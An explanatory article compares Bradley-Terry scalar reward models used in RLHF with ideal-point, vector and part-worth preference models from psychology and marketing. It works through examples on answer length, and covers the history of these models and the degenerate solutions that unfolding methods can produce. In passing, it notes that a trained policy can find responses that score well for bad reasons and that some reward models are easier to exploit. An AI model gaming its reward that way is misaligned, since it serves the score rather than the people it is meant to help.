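# Ideal-point and multidimensional preference models compared with single-score reward models

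## How comparisons become a single reward score

Ideal-point models and reward models are both statistical models of what people prefer. Psychologists and food researchers use ideal-point models, in which a person likes an item more the closer its properties are to that person's ideal combination. AI developers use reward models to score an AI system's responses, so that they can train the system to produce responses that score highly. Answer length is a simple case for comparing the two.

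Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. A 50-word answer leaves out the warning about hot water, a 200-word answer covers everything the person needs, and an 800-word answer adds a history of stain removal that delays the person while the stain dries. Length is an *attribute*, a measurable property of an item, like sweetness in a drink. *Utility* is a number for how much a person likes an item. A preference is *monotone* when utility only ever rises or only ever falls as an attribute increases, which is probably true of accuracy for most people. This person's preference for length is *non-monotone* because it changes direction. It is also *single-peaked* because utility rises to one best level, the *turning point*, and then falls.

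Researchers can't observe utilities directly, so they usually infer them from *paired comparisons*, in which a person sees two items and says which is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, justifies this method with the common argument that people often compare items more easily and reliably than they score them.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

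To get from choices back to numbers, one needs a rule that links the two. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a score r and sets the probability that a person chooses A over B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(r(B)-r(A))}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. In general the log-odds of choosing A equal r(A) − r(B).

Suppose the three answers about the shirt score 0 (50 words), 2 (200 words) and 0.9 (800 words). The 200-word answer scores 1.1 higher than the 800-word one, so the person picks it over that answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.1)), or about 0.75. It scores 2 higher than the 50-word answer, which gives a probability of about 0.88. The 800-word answer scores 0.9 higher than the 50-word one, so the person picks it with probability of about 0.71. The formula works equally well whether scores rise and then fall with length, as they do here, or only rise.

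Adding 10 to all three scores would not change any of the probabilities. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of methods for training language models on preferences, calls the reward "scale-free" for this reason. That term is slightly off, because only the zero point is arbitrary. The scale affects the probabilities, so doubling the scores would raise the 75% to 90%.

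### Fitting a reward model

A *reward model* is a model trained on human judgements to score an AI system's responses. If it gives each response a single number, that number is called a *scalar reward*. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how these models are usually built. A developer takes a language model already trained on a large body of text and replaces its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs one number. In the simplest version, the new layer is a *linear head*, which computes the reward as a weighted sum of the network's internal features. LLaMA 7B, a small open model, has 4,096 of these features, and GPT-3 has 12,288.

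The training data are triples of a prompt x, the response an annotator preferred, y_w, and the one they rejected, y_l. Annotators often provide more information than this. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback, Nathan Lambert mentions an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude. Annotators marked how strongly they preferred one response to the other and could not declare a tie. Lambert adds that almost everyone reduces such ratings to chosen and rejected before training, so slight and overwhelming preferences are recorded the same way.

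For each triple the developer computes the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and adjusts the network to make the average loss small. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the choice the annotator actually made. With the scores above, an annotator who picks 200 words over 800 produces a loss of about 0.29, and one who picks 800 over 200 produces about 1.39. The pressure on the gap between the two scores equals the probability the model had given to the opposite choice, 0.25 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, so surprising choices move the scores most. With a linear head and fixed features this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two sets of features.

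Because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, the data also cannot establish a common zero across prompts. Adding 5 to the score of every answer about wine stains and nothing to any answer about tax would not change the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore warns that the absolute value of a Bradley-Terry reward has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), however, recommends models of this type for "absolute quality assessments" that can serve as a threshold for filtering images. That may work in practice, but it depends on how the network generalises from one prompt to another, or on later calibration, because the comparisons don't supply the threshold.

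### From the score to the trained language model

The reward model is a means to an end. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers first train a language model to imitate good answers written by people, then fit a reward model to comparisons, and finally train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In this last stage the language model is the *policy*, written π: for each prompt it defines a probability for every possible response. The standard objective is

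$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where π_ref is the language model as it stood before this stage and the KL divergence measures how far π has moved away from it. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate. A policy that moves far from its starting point can find responses that score well for bad reasons. The number β sets how much each bit of movement costs.

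The exact solution to this problem, which Raheja and Pochhi and many others use, is to multiply the old probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. If the old model produced each of the three answers a third of the time and β is 1, the new model gives the 50-word answer 9% of the time, the 200-word answer 68% and the 800-word answer 23%. With β at 0.25, the 200-word answer gets about 99%. A score that peaks at the right length therefore shifts the policy towards that length. If the fitted score had kept rising past 200 words, the 800-word answer would have become the most likely.

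In practice nobody can list all possible responses, so developers approximate the solution with an algorithm such as Proximal Policy Optimization, which samples responses, scores them and changes the policy in small steps. Direct Preference Optimization fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It still converts comparisons into scores through the Bradley-Terry formula, as Raheja and Pochhi point out, so it keeps the assumptions behind the reward model.

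### Three assumptions in one scalar

A single Bradley-Terry reward model combines three assumptions that critics often run together.

A single-score reward model gives each response one number, which stays the same whatever the response is compared with. Lambert objects that this number has to stand for helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste all at once. The number alone can't show why a response scored badly, because a good answer that runs too long can score the same as a mediocre one of the right length. But a single score can still peak at the best level of each attribute. For example, a score could start at zero and lose a point for each 100 words away from the best length and another for each step away from the best level of formality. Developers who prefer several scores can still use Bradley-Terry. *LexReward* (2026), which deals with language models for legal work,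 trains a separate Bradley-Terry model for each of three aspects of an answer.

Another assumption is that the odds of a choice depend only on the difference between the two numbers. The *link function* turns this difference into a probability. In Bradley-Terry it is the logistic function σ, so a gap of 1.1 means odds of three to one whether the two answers differ by a sentence or have nothing in common. People may not choose this way. With the same gap in utility, they could be nearly certain which of two almost identical answers is better but waver between two very different ones. Each answer would still have a single number, but the model would need a different way to turn those numbers into choice probabilities.

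The remaining assumption is that one scoring function serves everybody. The reward r(x, y) depends on the prompt x and the response y, but not on the person judging. If Ana likes 50-word answers and Ben likes 800-word answers, a separate Bradley-Terry model could fit each of them well. The problem comes from *pooling*, which means fitting one model to many people's choices without recording who chose what. *Open Rubric System* (2026) says that the scalar interface "inevitably compresses heterogeneous preferences into a single number". If the preferences differ between people, this is an objection to pooling, and a separate scalar reward function for each person would address it.

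None of the three assumptions states that more of an attribute is better. The function r can take any shape, including one that peaks at 200 words, so the formula alone cannot explain why a trained assistant writes 800 words to people who wanted 200. The network may have failed to represent the peak, or the annotators may never have seen an answer that was too long. Pooling may have merged several peaks into a different shape, or the policy may have moved into a range of lengths where the reward model's scores were unreliable.

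### Where the two traditions come from

Both traditions grew out of attempts to measure something that can't be measured directly. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published the law of comparative judgment, which derives a scale from how often people judge one stimulus to exceed another. Thurstone treated each impression as a noisy draw, and the most familiar version of his model uses the cumulative normal curve as its link function. In the same decade, Ernst Zermelo developed for tournaments what is now called the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented independently in 1952. The Elo rating used in chess is closely related.

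Clyde Coombs, a mathematical psychologist at the University of Michigan, placed people and items on the same scale. In his model, each person has an *ideal point*, the combination of attribute levels they would like best, and ranks items by how close they are to it. His 1950 method of *unfolding* recovers the positions of both items and ideal points from people's preference rankings. Marketing researchers and sensory scientists adopted this approach because two customers who disagree about how sweet a drink should be may differ only in their ideal points.

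AI developers inherited the comparison tradition. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) traces the present design to two 2022 projects, OpenAI's InstructGPT and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which both put a Bradley-Terry head on a language model and used its output as the reward. Lambert goes back to the Port-Royal Logic of 1662 and gives most weight to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 theorem, which shows that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of a single utility function. In Lambert's view, annotators satisfy essentially none of these axioms, because their preferences drift, depend on framing and are sometimes circular. This weakens the philosophical case for a scalar more than the statistical one. Bradley-Terry makes no assumptions about gambles and needs only scores that reproduce how often each option in a pair is chosen, although circular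 preferences would weaken both cases.

The two lines do occasionally meet. Sang Truong, in *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, presents the ideal-point model a few pages before Bradley-Terry and RLHF. (The slides write utility as distance plus noise, which would have people choosing the item farthest from their ideal. The distance needs a minus sign.)

### How widely developers use Bradley-Terry models in 2026

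Bradley-Terry is still the default in textbooks and research papers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the basis of the most common reward-model objective, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, from October, says it "dominates current practice". *Open Rubric System* calls scalar models the standard in RLHF, even though it proposes an alternative to them. Scalar models also lead two widely used tests of reward models, RewardBench and RM-Bench, according to *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026).

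Several developers of large open models, however, report moving to *generative reward models*, language models that write out an assessment before reaching a verdict, sometimes guided by a *rubric*, or list of criteria. For tasks whose results are hard to check, DeepSeek dropped conventional scalar reward models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and had the language model itself judge responses, with rubrics guiding the training data. NVIDIA chose a generative reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), citing evidence that such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones. *GLM-5* (2026) reports using a mixture of rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models, and found the generative ones harder to exploit but noisier.

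Model size also seems to matter. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that scalar models did better than generative models at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little from growing to 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. The evidence suggests that Bradley-Terry remains the common reference point, though at least some of the most capable open models no longer rely on it for their reward. Descriptions of "standard" practice are researchers' impressions of their field, not counts, and the largest commercial developers publish too little for anyone to check those impressions.

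A reward model that writes an assessment still produces scores. The generative model used for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) generates an analysis of the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, followed by a helpfulness score for each and a ranking of the pair. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) trains a generative model on pairs of responses with a loss close to the Bradley-Terry loss. Both handle length separately. *Step 3.5 Flash* lowers the reward of overlong responses, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* adds a conciseness bonus that depends on the quality of the response.

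## Vector models and ideal-point models

The Bradley-Terry formula does not specify how a score depends on an item's attributes. Psychologists and marketing researchers usually restrict that dependence so that a formula fitted to a dozen drinks can predict how much somebody will like a thirteenth. Their models differ in how they allow preference to vary with the attributes. In this section, x is the list of an item's attribute levels, not a prompt, and p is the number of attributes.

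### From a direction to an ideal point

In the *vector model*, utility is a weighted sum of the attribute levels, so liking rises without limit along one direction in attribute space. Carroll and De Soete (1991), in *Toward a New Paradigm for the Study of Multiattribute Choice Behavior*, represent the weights as an arrow from the origin and project each item perpendicularly onto the arrow's line. The farther an item's projection falls in the arrow's direction, the more the person likes the item, and items with the same projection tie. A linear head computes the same kind of weighted sum, but uses a network's internal features instead of measured attributes.

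An ideal-point model represents a person's preferences by a most-preferred point, a, rather than a preferred direction, and utility falls with the squared distance from a. In the circular version, a step of a given size away from a lowers utility by the same amount whichever attribute changes, so items that the person likes equally lie on a circle around a. The elliptical version gives each attribute its own weight, which turns the circles into ellipses. Someone who cares a lot about length and little about formality, for example, will accept an item that is far from their ideal formality.

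In the full quadratic version, the attributes can also interact, which tilts the ellipses. *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (Xu and Davenport, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who wants one material in a $50 shoe and a different one in a $200 shoe. It measures closeness to the ideal with a Mahalanobis distance, the square root of (x − a)ᵀM(x − a), where the diagonal entries of the matrix M are the attribute weights and the off-diagonal entries are the interactions.

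Marketing researchers often prefer not to assume a shape for the preference function. In *conjoint analysis*, people judge products described as combinations of attribute levels, and the researcher estimates how much each level contributed to their judgments. The *part-worth model* gives every tested level its own value and adds up the values of a product's levels. A researcher who tested answers of 50, 200 and 800 words would estimate how much better or worse 200 and 800 are than 50, and interpolate for 400.

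| Model | Utility | Items liked equally lie on | Parameters | p = 2 | p = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | $\sum_h w_h x_h$ | parallel straight lines | p | 2 | 10 |
| Circular ideal point | $-c\sum_h (x_h-a_h)^2$ | circles | p + 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Elliptical ideal point | $-\sum_h c_h (x_h-a_h)^2$ | upright ellipses | 2p | 4 | 20 |
| Full quadratic | $-(x-a)^{\top}M(x-a)$ | tilted ellipses | p(p + 3)/2 | 5 | 65 |
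| Part-worth, four levels each | $\sum_h v_h(x_h)$ | no fixed shape | 3p | 6 | 30 |

The counts exclude any additive constant, because paired comparisons can't identify it. They apply when choice probabilities fix the scale of utility. With only error-free rankings, each count drops by one, because doubling every utility leaves the order unchanged.

Cattin and Punj (1984), in *Factors Influencing the Selection of Preference Model Form for Continuous Utility Functions*, rank the vector model as the least flexible, followed by the ideal-point model and then the part-worth model. This order holds for one attribute at a time. But a part-worth model adds up separate contributions from each attribute, so unlike a full quadratic model, it can't represent a shoe buyer whose favourite material depends on the price.

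More flexible models need more data. Cattin and Punj simulated people judging products with six attributes at three levels each, fitted linear, quadratic and part-worth models, and correlated the estimated utilities with the true ones. With 36 products and little noise, the quadratic and part-worth models both averaged 0.98 and the linear model 0.94. With 18 products and heavy noise, the linear model averaged 0.71 and the other two 0.65. The quadratic and part-worth models tie because, with three levels, they have the same number of parameters and fit equally well. Forcing every fitted curve to be monotone brought all three models to about 0.80. This constraint was justified only because every true curve in the simulation was monotone, so it doesn't help anyone looking for a turning point.

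### Which attributes call for which model

Sawtooth Software's *The CPM System for Composite Product Mapping* (2004), a manual for market researchers, recommends the vector model for attributes such as efficiency, economy and quality. It recommends ideal points for attributes where there can be "too much of a good thing", such as strength of flavour or the softness of a car seat. For simplicity, Sawtooth uses the circular version of the ideal-point model, so the model can represent people who want different amounts of an attribute but not people who disagree about which attribute matters more.

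Researchers can also fit both models to the same data and compare the results. *Two logit models for external analysis of preferences* (Cooper and Nakanishi, 1983) does this with two older sets of comparisons. In the first, 143 male employees compared nine packages of extra salary, vacation and retirement contributions. Few people object to a higher salary, and a vector model accounted for 83% of the variance in the log-odds of choice. An elliptical ideal-point model accounted for 88% with three more parameters, a gain that just missed statistical significance. In the second, tasters compared canned green beans with different amounts of salt and sugar in the brine. The vector model accounted for 24% of the variance and the ideal-point model for 40% with only two more parameters, a highly significant gain.

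Cooper and Nakanishi allowed the weights c_h to be negative. If all of them are negative, a is an *anti-ideal*, the combination the person likes least, and utility rises in every direction away from it. Mixed signs produce a saddle, where a middling amount of one attribute is best and a middling amount of another is worst. The "squared distance" can then be negative, which makes "distance" an odd name for it, but Cooper and Nakanishi considered the extra freedom an asset in consumer research. Commercial software still offers this freedom. XLSTAT's *Preference Mapping (PREFMAP)* lists the vector, circular, elliptical and quadratic models, and its maps use different symbols for ideals, anti-ideals and saddle points.

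### Three answers and one ideal point

Suppose a person judges answers by length, in hundreds of words, and by formality, on a scale from 0 to 6. Their ideal is 200 words at formality 3, so a = (2, 3). They choose among three answers, A at (1, 2), B at (4, 3) and C at (3, 6).

The squared distance from the ideal to A is (1 − 2)² + (2 − 3)² = 2. For B it is 4 and for C it is 10, so the person ranks them A, B, C. If the same two numbers, 2 and 3, are instead used as the weights of a vector model, the scores are 8 for A, 17 for B and 24 for C, which reverses the order. Van Deun, Groenen and Delbeke (2005), in *VIPSCAL*, make the same point with a drawing of one judge and four items, where identical coordinates give the order C, B, A, D by distance and C, D, B, A by projection. Readers therefore need to know which model produced a map of products and people to interpret it.

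If errors in length count four times as much as errors in formality, the weighted squared distances in the example are 5, 16 and 13 for A, B and C, so C overtakes B. An interaction can be added by subtracting the product of the two deviations from the original squared distance, which reduces the penalty for overshooting on both attributes together. The ranking is still A, B, C, but the best formality now depends on the length. It is 4 for a 400-word answer and 2.5 for a 100-word one.

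The choice between A and B depends on which side of a line the person's ideal point falls. The line crosses the segment from A to B at its midpoint, at right angles, so every point on it is equally far from both. Here the line is 3a₁ + a₂ = 10. The person's ideal gives 3 × 2 + 3 = 9, which puts it on A's side. Someone who wanted 300 words at the same formality would have a value of 12 and choose B.

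The other two pairs have halfway lines of their own. All three lines meet at (2, 4) and cut the plane into six wedges, one for each possible ranking of the three answers. The ideal points closer to A than to B or C make up A's *Voronoi cell*. *Euclidean Revealed Preferences*, a paper on spatial models of voting, notes that a single vote for a candidate is compatible with an ideal point anywhere in that candidate's cell. <br>

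One choice therefore locates a person only roughly, and further comparisons narrow the region. The model also rules out some rankings. If the three answers differed only in length, nobody could like the middle one least, so two of the six rankings would be impossible. *Euclidean Revealed Preferences* reports that Bogomolnaia and Laslier worked out in 2007 how many dimensions ideal points need to reproduce a set of rankings.

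For a given pair of items, a person's choice is also firmer the farther their ideal point is from the halfway line. If the score is minus the squared distance, the person's log-odds of choosing A over B are 4 − 2 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. The log-odds are always twice the product of the distance between the two items and the ideal point's distance from the halfway line, here 2 × 3.16 × 0.316. The political scientist Keith Poole uses the geometry of these score differences to estimate legislators' ideal points from their votes.

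Plain distance would give the same ranking as squared distance but a probability of only 0.64. Cooper and Nakanishi prefer squared distance because it makes utility nearly flat close to the ideal, so small errors hardly matter and larger ones matter increasingly.

### Expanding the squared distance

The relation between the two kinds of model comes down to one line of algebra:

$$-\lVert x-a\rVert^2 = 2\,a\cdot x-\lVert x\rVert^2-\lVert a\rVert^2$$

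Here ‖x‖ is the item's *norm*, its distance from the origin. The last term is the same for every item, so it cancels when a person compares two items. The remaining score is a vector model's weighted sum, with weights 2a, minus the item's squared norm. For A, B and C, the weighted sums are 16, 34 and 48 and the squared norms are 5, 25 and 45, so the scores are 11, 9 and 3. The weighted sum alone would rank C first and A last, and subtracting the squared norm reverses the order.

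For one person with a fixed ideal point, this expression is an ordinary scalar utility. Cooper and Nakanishi put a utility of this kind, with a weight for each attribute, into the Bradley-Terry formula.

A weighted sum of length and formality alone can't express that utility's peak at (2, 3), because along any straight line in attribute space such a sum only rises, only falls or stays level. Adding the squared norm as a third input makes the peak possible, with weights of 4 on length, 6 on formality and −1 on the squared norm. An elliptical model needs the square of each attribute as a separate input, and a full quadratic model also needs the products of the attributes. Cooper and Nakanishi fit the elliptical model as a regression on levels and squares, then recover the ideal by dividing each linear coefficient by minus twice the coefficient on the square. For length that is 4/2 = 2, or 200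 words. A reward model with a linear head can also have a turning point in length, provided that some of the network's features are nonlinear in length.

An ideal-point model becomes a vector model when every item has the same norm. Many AI systems represent a text as an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that places similar texts near each other, and rescale each embedding to norm 1. The squared norm then cancels along with ‖a‖², so ranking items by closeness to a is the same as ranking them by a·x.

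In such a system, more of a coordinate isn't always better. Take three items of norm 1, at (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0), and weights of 0.8 and 0.6. The scores are 0.96, 1 and 0.80, so the score rises and then falls as the first coordinate increases, because more of one coordinate means less of the other on this part of the circle. The equivalence also depends on using Euclidean distance. With a Mahalanobis distance, xᵀMx has to be constant, and rescaling the items to norm 1 doesn't generally make it constant.

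### A vector as an ideal point far away

Carroll described the vector model in 1972 as an ideal-point model whose ideal points lie at infinity. As an ideal point moves farther away, the circles of equal liking around it approach the parallel lines of a vector model, because a small piece of a very large circle is nearly straight. The same thing happens in Cooper and Nakanishi's regression when the coefficient on a squared term shrinks to zero and the estimated ideal point moves toward infinity.

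The ideal point doesn't always have to move far to give the same order as the vector model. In the example, moving it from (2, 3) to (3, 4.5) is enough to give C, B, A. This is why a preference can look monotone in one study and single-peaked in another. Cattin and Punj list sugar content as an ideal-point attribute over a wide range of levels, but as possibly monotone over a narrower range. If all the drinks compared are less sweet than somebody wants, the comparisons will show only that the person prefers sweeter drinks.

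Van Deun and colleagues warn against treating a distant ideal point as a vector. They imagine two companies that hire on tests of verbal and performance intelligence. Both want very high scores on both tests, but one ranks candidates with a vector and the other by distance to a remote ideal. The companies agree about most candidates but disagree about the top two, whose total scores are almost equal. The vector company picks the one with the slightly higher total, while the distance company picks the one whose two scores are more balanced.

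Vector and ideal-point models can rank two items differently even when the ideal is far from both. Suppose one candidate scores (5, 5) and another scores (8, 2.1). A vector model with equal weights ranks the second higher, 10.1 to 10. An ideal-point model with its ideal at (50, 50) ranks the first higher, and the order doesn't change until the ideal passes about (92, 92). More generally, suppose a rival lies on the line to the ideal, at distance D + g from it. The other item is ahead by a small gap g in the direction of the ideal but lies a distance s off to the side. The two models disagree whenever s² > g² + 2gD. For any pair with a nonzero gap, they agree once D is large enough, but the D required can be very large when g is close to zero.

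Van Deun and colleagues found this problem in rankings of ten psychology journals by 39 academic staff. When they replaced one judge's remote ideal point with a vector, two pairs of journals changed places. They conclude that Carroll's description is true in the limit but not very useful in practice. That seems right for rankings in which many items are nearly tied, but the distinction will often not matter for a rough account of who likes what.

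### What one ideal point cannot express

A model with a single ideal point allows only one peak in preference. Cattin and Punj give the example of tea, which many people like iced or hot but not lukewarm. A part-worth model handles this easily. A quadratic model can fit it only by making lukewarm an anti-ideal, and would then predict that people like tea better the closer it gets to boiling. Cattin and Punj suspect that two peaks are rare within one person and more often come from combining different people's preferences, as when some customers want a detergent with a lot of suds and others want very little. They also suggest that iced and hot tea are different products, which would preserve the single-peak model but partly assumes the conclusion.

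A person's ideal point may also change. The person with wine on a shirt wants 200 words now but might want 800 when writing an essay on the chemistry of dyes. If the researcher records the situation, each situation can have its own ideal point, and a reward model at least takes the prompt as input. Other influences are harder to record. In the green bean data, Cooper and Nakanishi got a significantly better fit by letting the ideal amounts of salt and sugar depend on the order in which tasters tried the two samples. Carroll and De Soete go further and let the ideal point vary at random from one choice to the next.

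Finally, the assumed distance can be wrong. A squared distance treats overshooting and undershooting the ideal by the same amount as equally bad, but a person may mind one more than the other. The unit of measurement also matters. The person with the stained shirt ranked the 200-word answer first, the 800-word answer second and the 50-word answer last. If a researcher measures length in words, only an ideal between 425 and 500 words reproduces that order, although the person wanted about 200. If the researcher counts doublings of length instead, the ideal falls between 200 and 400 words. Both units fit the ranking perfectly, so these three answers alone would not reveal the mistake.

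## How ideal points are estimated and when estimation fails

With only three answers, a researcher could not tell whether the person with the stained shirt wanted 200 words or 450. Studies of real products usually include about a dozen items, which helps less than one might expect.

Researchers locate ideal points in two ways. In *external analysis*, they first map the products from their measured properties, then look for the point on the map where each person's liking peaks. In *internal analysis*, they build the map from the preferences themselves. Sensory scientists call both *preference mapping*.

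### Starting from measured attributes

The best-known program for external analysis is PREFMAP, which grew out of work by J. D. Carroll and J. J. Chang at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1960s. Trained tasters first score every product on attributes such as sweetness and thickness. The researcher condenses these scores into two or three coordinates, usually with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the products differ most. Consumers then rate how much they like each product. The researcher regresses each consumer's ratings on the coordinates and, for an ideal-point model, on their squares. The coefficients of the ideal-point model give the location of the consumer's ideal. PREFMAP can fit a vector model to some consumers and an ideal-point model to others, but the user has to choose the model for each consumer before the analysis starts, as Van Deun and colleagues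 point out.

External analysis can also use paired comparisons. *A Consumer-Based Methodology for the Identification of New Product Ideas* presents LINMAP, which uses linear programming to find the ideal point and attribute weights that best agree with one person's choices. In the Ideal Mapping technique of *Construction of an Ideal Map (IdMap) based on the ideal profiles*, consumers instead describe their ideal product directly, and the map shows where those descriptions fall. This avoids fitting a curve to each person's liking, but people must be able to describe a product they may never have tasted.

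External analysis misses any attribute the tasters didn't score, and it can also lose one they did score. If ten lemonades differ a lot in colour and only slightly in bitterness, the condensed map may leave out bitterness, even if bitterness decides which lemonade people like.

### Ten ratings and six coefficients

In a tutorial by XLSTAT, 99 consumers rate 10 samples of a product, but each regression uses only one person's 10 ratings. A model fitted to ratings also needs an intercept, so it has one more parameter than the same model fitted to comparisons. The table shows how many coefficients each model needs on a map with two or three dimensions, and the average share of variance the model would explain for a person who rated the 10 samples at random. That share is the number of coefficients, excluding the intercept, divided by 9.

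| Model | Coefficients, 2 dimensions | Variance explained in random ratings | Coefficients, 3 dimensions | Variance explained in random ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | 3 | 22% | 4 | 33% |
| Circular ideal point | 4 | 33% | 5 | 44% |
| Elliptical ideal point | 5 | 44% | 7 | 67% |
| Full quadratic | 6 | 56% | 10 | 100% |

When a person has rated 10 products, a full quadratic model in two dimensions that explains half the variance in those ratings fits them slightly worse than it would fit random ratings on average. In three dimensions, the model has 10 coefficients, so it fits any 10 ratings perfectly. Averaging the ratings of similar consumers reduces the noise, but it doesn't add any products, and it assumes that those consumers share an ideal point.

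### Ideals off the map, worst points and saddles

Small errors in the ratings can also move the estimated ideal a long way. Suppose somebody rates answers of 100, 200 and 300 words several times, and the average ratings are 6, 7 and 6.5 out of 9. The parabola through these ratings peaks at 217 words. If the middle rating were 6.3, the peak would be at 450 words, which is longer than any answer the person saw. The peak moves towards infinity as the middle rating falls to 6.25, where the three ratings lie on a straight line and there is no peak. Below 6.25 the curve opens upwards, so its turning point is the worst length instead of the ideal one. That point is at minus 50 words if the middle rating is 6.2, and at 150 words if it is 6.

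An ideal length of 450 words is an extrapolation. The ratings show only that liking had not clearly started to fall by 300 words. The figure of 450 comes from assuming that liking follows a parabola.

With two or more attributes, the fitted surface may also be a saddle, in which case the person has no ideal point on the map. In a full quadratic, negative coefficients on the squared terms don't rule this out. For example, −x² − y² + 3xy is a saddle because it decreases away from the origin along both axes but increases along the diagonal x = y.

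A researcher can rule out worst points and saddles by requiring that liking never rises as one moves away from the ideal. In the Mahalanobis distance, this means M must be positive semidefinite. Xu and Davenport impose this condition but also prove that, for a fixed M, one can identify the ideal point from the data if and only if M gives positive weight to every direction. If the fitted weight in some direction is zero, the ideal could lie anywhere along it.

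Their data show that even a proper peak may be misleading. They took 100 applicants to a PhD programme at Georgia Tech, assumed that the department preferred applicants offered fellowships to those only admitted, and both to those rejected, and formed all 3,333 possible comparisons between the groups. The estimated ideal applicant had a grade average of 4.06, on a scale that ends at 4.0, and scored 162.5 out of 170 on the quantitative part of the GRE, an admissions test. Taken literally, the GRE estimate means that the department would prefer a score of 162.5 to a perfect one.

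Xu and Davenport expected the true ideal to be the maximum on every feature. They attribute the discrepancy to criteria missing from the data, because many rejected applicants had better test scores than some of the fellowship holders. The estimated preference for a measured attribute can therefore have a turning point that nobody's actual preferences have, because the attribute is correlated with something the researcher left out.

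### Building the map from preferences

Internal analysis doesn't require a tasting panel. MDPREF, a 1969 program also from Bell Laboratories, does this kind of analysis using a table with a row for each person and a column for each product. It chooses the products' positions and the people's arrows together so that the projections match the table as closely as possible. Because this is a vector model, MDPREF can't find an ideal point.

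Euclidean distance ideal point mapping estimates each person's ideal point as the spot on the product map whose distances to the products best match that person's liking scores, with the products they like most closest to it. Tubbs, Oupadissakoon and colleagues (2010), in *Performance and representation of Euclidian Distance Ideal Point Mapping (EDIPM)*, examined a version with a third dimension.

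Coombs's unfolding, which places people and products in the same space, can use choices instead of rankings. DeSarbo, De Soete and Eliashberg (1987), in *A New Stochastic Multidimensional Unfolding Model*, estimate such a space for consumers and brands from paired comparisons alone.

All of these methods need many people who judged the same products and disagreed about them. The axes are unlabeled, so a researcher has to guess what they stand for or relate them to measurements afterwards. A map built from preferences can also put very different products close together. In an example from Sawtooth Software, the hottest and coldest cups may end up side by side because the data show only that everybody rejects both.

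### Solutions that fit well and mean nothing

Unfolding has a more serious problem. A typical program starts with an arrangement of points and measures the distance from each person to each product. It then replaces each person's ranks with the numbers that come closest to these distances without decreasing from the favourite to the least favourite. *Stress* measures the remaining mismatch between these numbers and the distances. The program moves the points to reduce the stress and repeats these steps until the stress stops falling.

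The numbers are allowed to tie, which leaves a loophole. Suppose the program puts all the people at one point and all the products at another, so that every distance is 5. The sequence 5, 5, 5 never decreases, so the stress is zero whatever order people ranked the products in. This is a *degenerate solution*, one that fits well but has no useful interpretation.

Busing (2010), in *Advances in multidimensional unfolding*, traces the attempts to prevent this. In 1968 Eddy Roskam divided each person's mismatch by the variance of that person's distances, which rules out exactly equal distances. His program still produced maps with the products arranged around an empty ellipse. Roskam took the result as a reason to doubt that people choose by distance at all, but Busing attributes it to the algorithm. Busing lists nine key contributions up to 1999, several of which tried to fix the problem.

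Researchers came to judge each new method by one data set, in which 21 MBA students and their wives ranked 15 breakfast items. Willem Heiser conjectured that when a published map had a sensible arrangement, it was probably only because somebody had stopped the program before it converged.

Part of the reason is that rankings only loosely constrain where the points belong. The 42 breakfast rankings contain 4,410 comparisons, each between one person's distances to two foods. A full ranking of the distances among all 57 points would contain about 1.27 million comparisons.

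Busing, Groenen and Heiser (2005), in *Avoiding Degeneracy in Multidimensional Unfolding by Penalizing on the Coefficient of Variation*, say that unfolding methods suffer from degeneracy "in almost all circumstances". They add a penalty when the numbers that replace the ranks vary too little, which discourages solutions with nearly equal distances. They report clear benefits on two real data sets.

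Van Deun, Groenen and colleagues (2005) argue in *Interpreting degenerate solutions in unfolding by use of the vector model* that degenerate maps still contain real information about preferences, which becomes visible when the researcher redraws some people as vectors or uses signed distances. If so, the fitted solution may preserve the preferences, but a person's position on the map no longer indicates the amounts they would like best.

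### What happened when VIPSCAL mixed vectors and ideal points

In many degenerate maps, a few people's ideal points lie far from everything else. If a distant ideal point were equivalent to a vector, a program that could represent each person either way would replace those points with vectors and leave a readable map. Van Deun and colleagues built VIPSCAL to do this. For each person, it picks the representation that fits better, or the vector if the two fit equally well.

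Even the best of 50 random starts failed on the psychology journal rankings. It still had ideal points far from everything else, and replacing those points with vectors would have changed the order of some pairs of journals.

Van Deun and colleagues then kept all ideal points within one unit of the centre and fixed the spread of the products. This made the journal map readable, with experimental psychologists close to the journals they consulted. The map reproduced up to 84.5% of the pairwise preferences.

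The breakfast data show why a researcher can't just pick the solution with the lowest loss. When the program had to place every ideal point on a circle, the best of 50 random starts reached a loss of 0.19, lower than the 0.23 from a start computed from the data. But the solution from the random start piled most of the foods and 15 of the people together, and it reproduced only 65% of the pairwise preferences. The other solution was readable and reproduced 76%.

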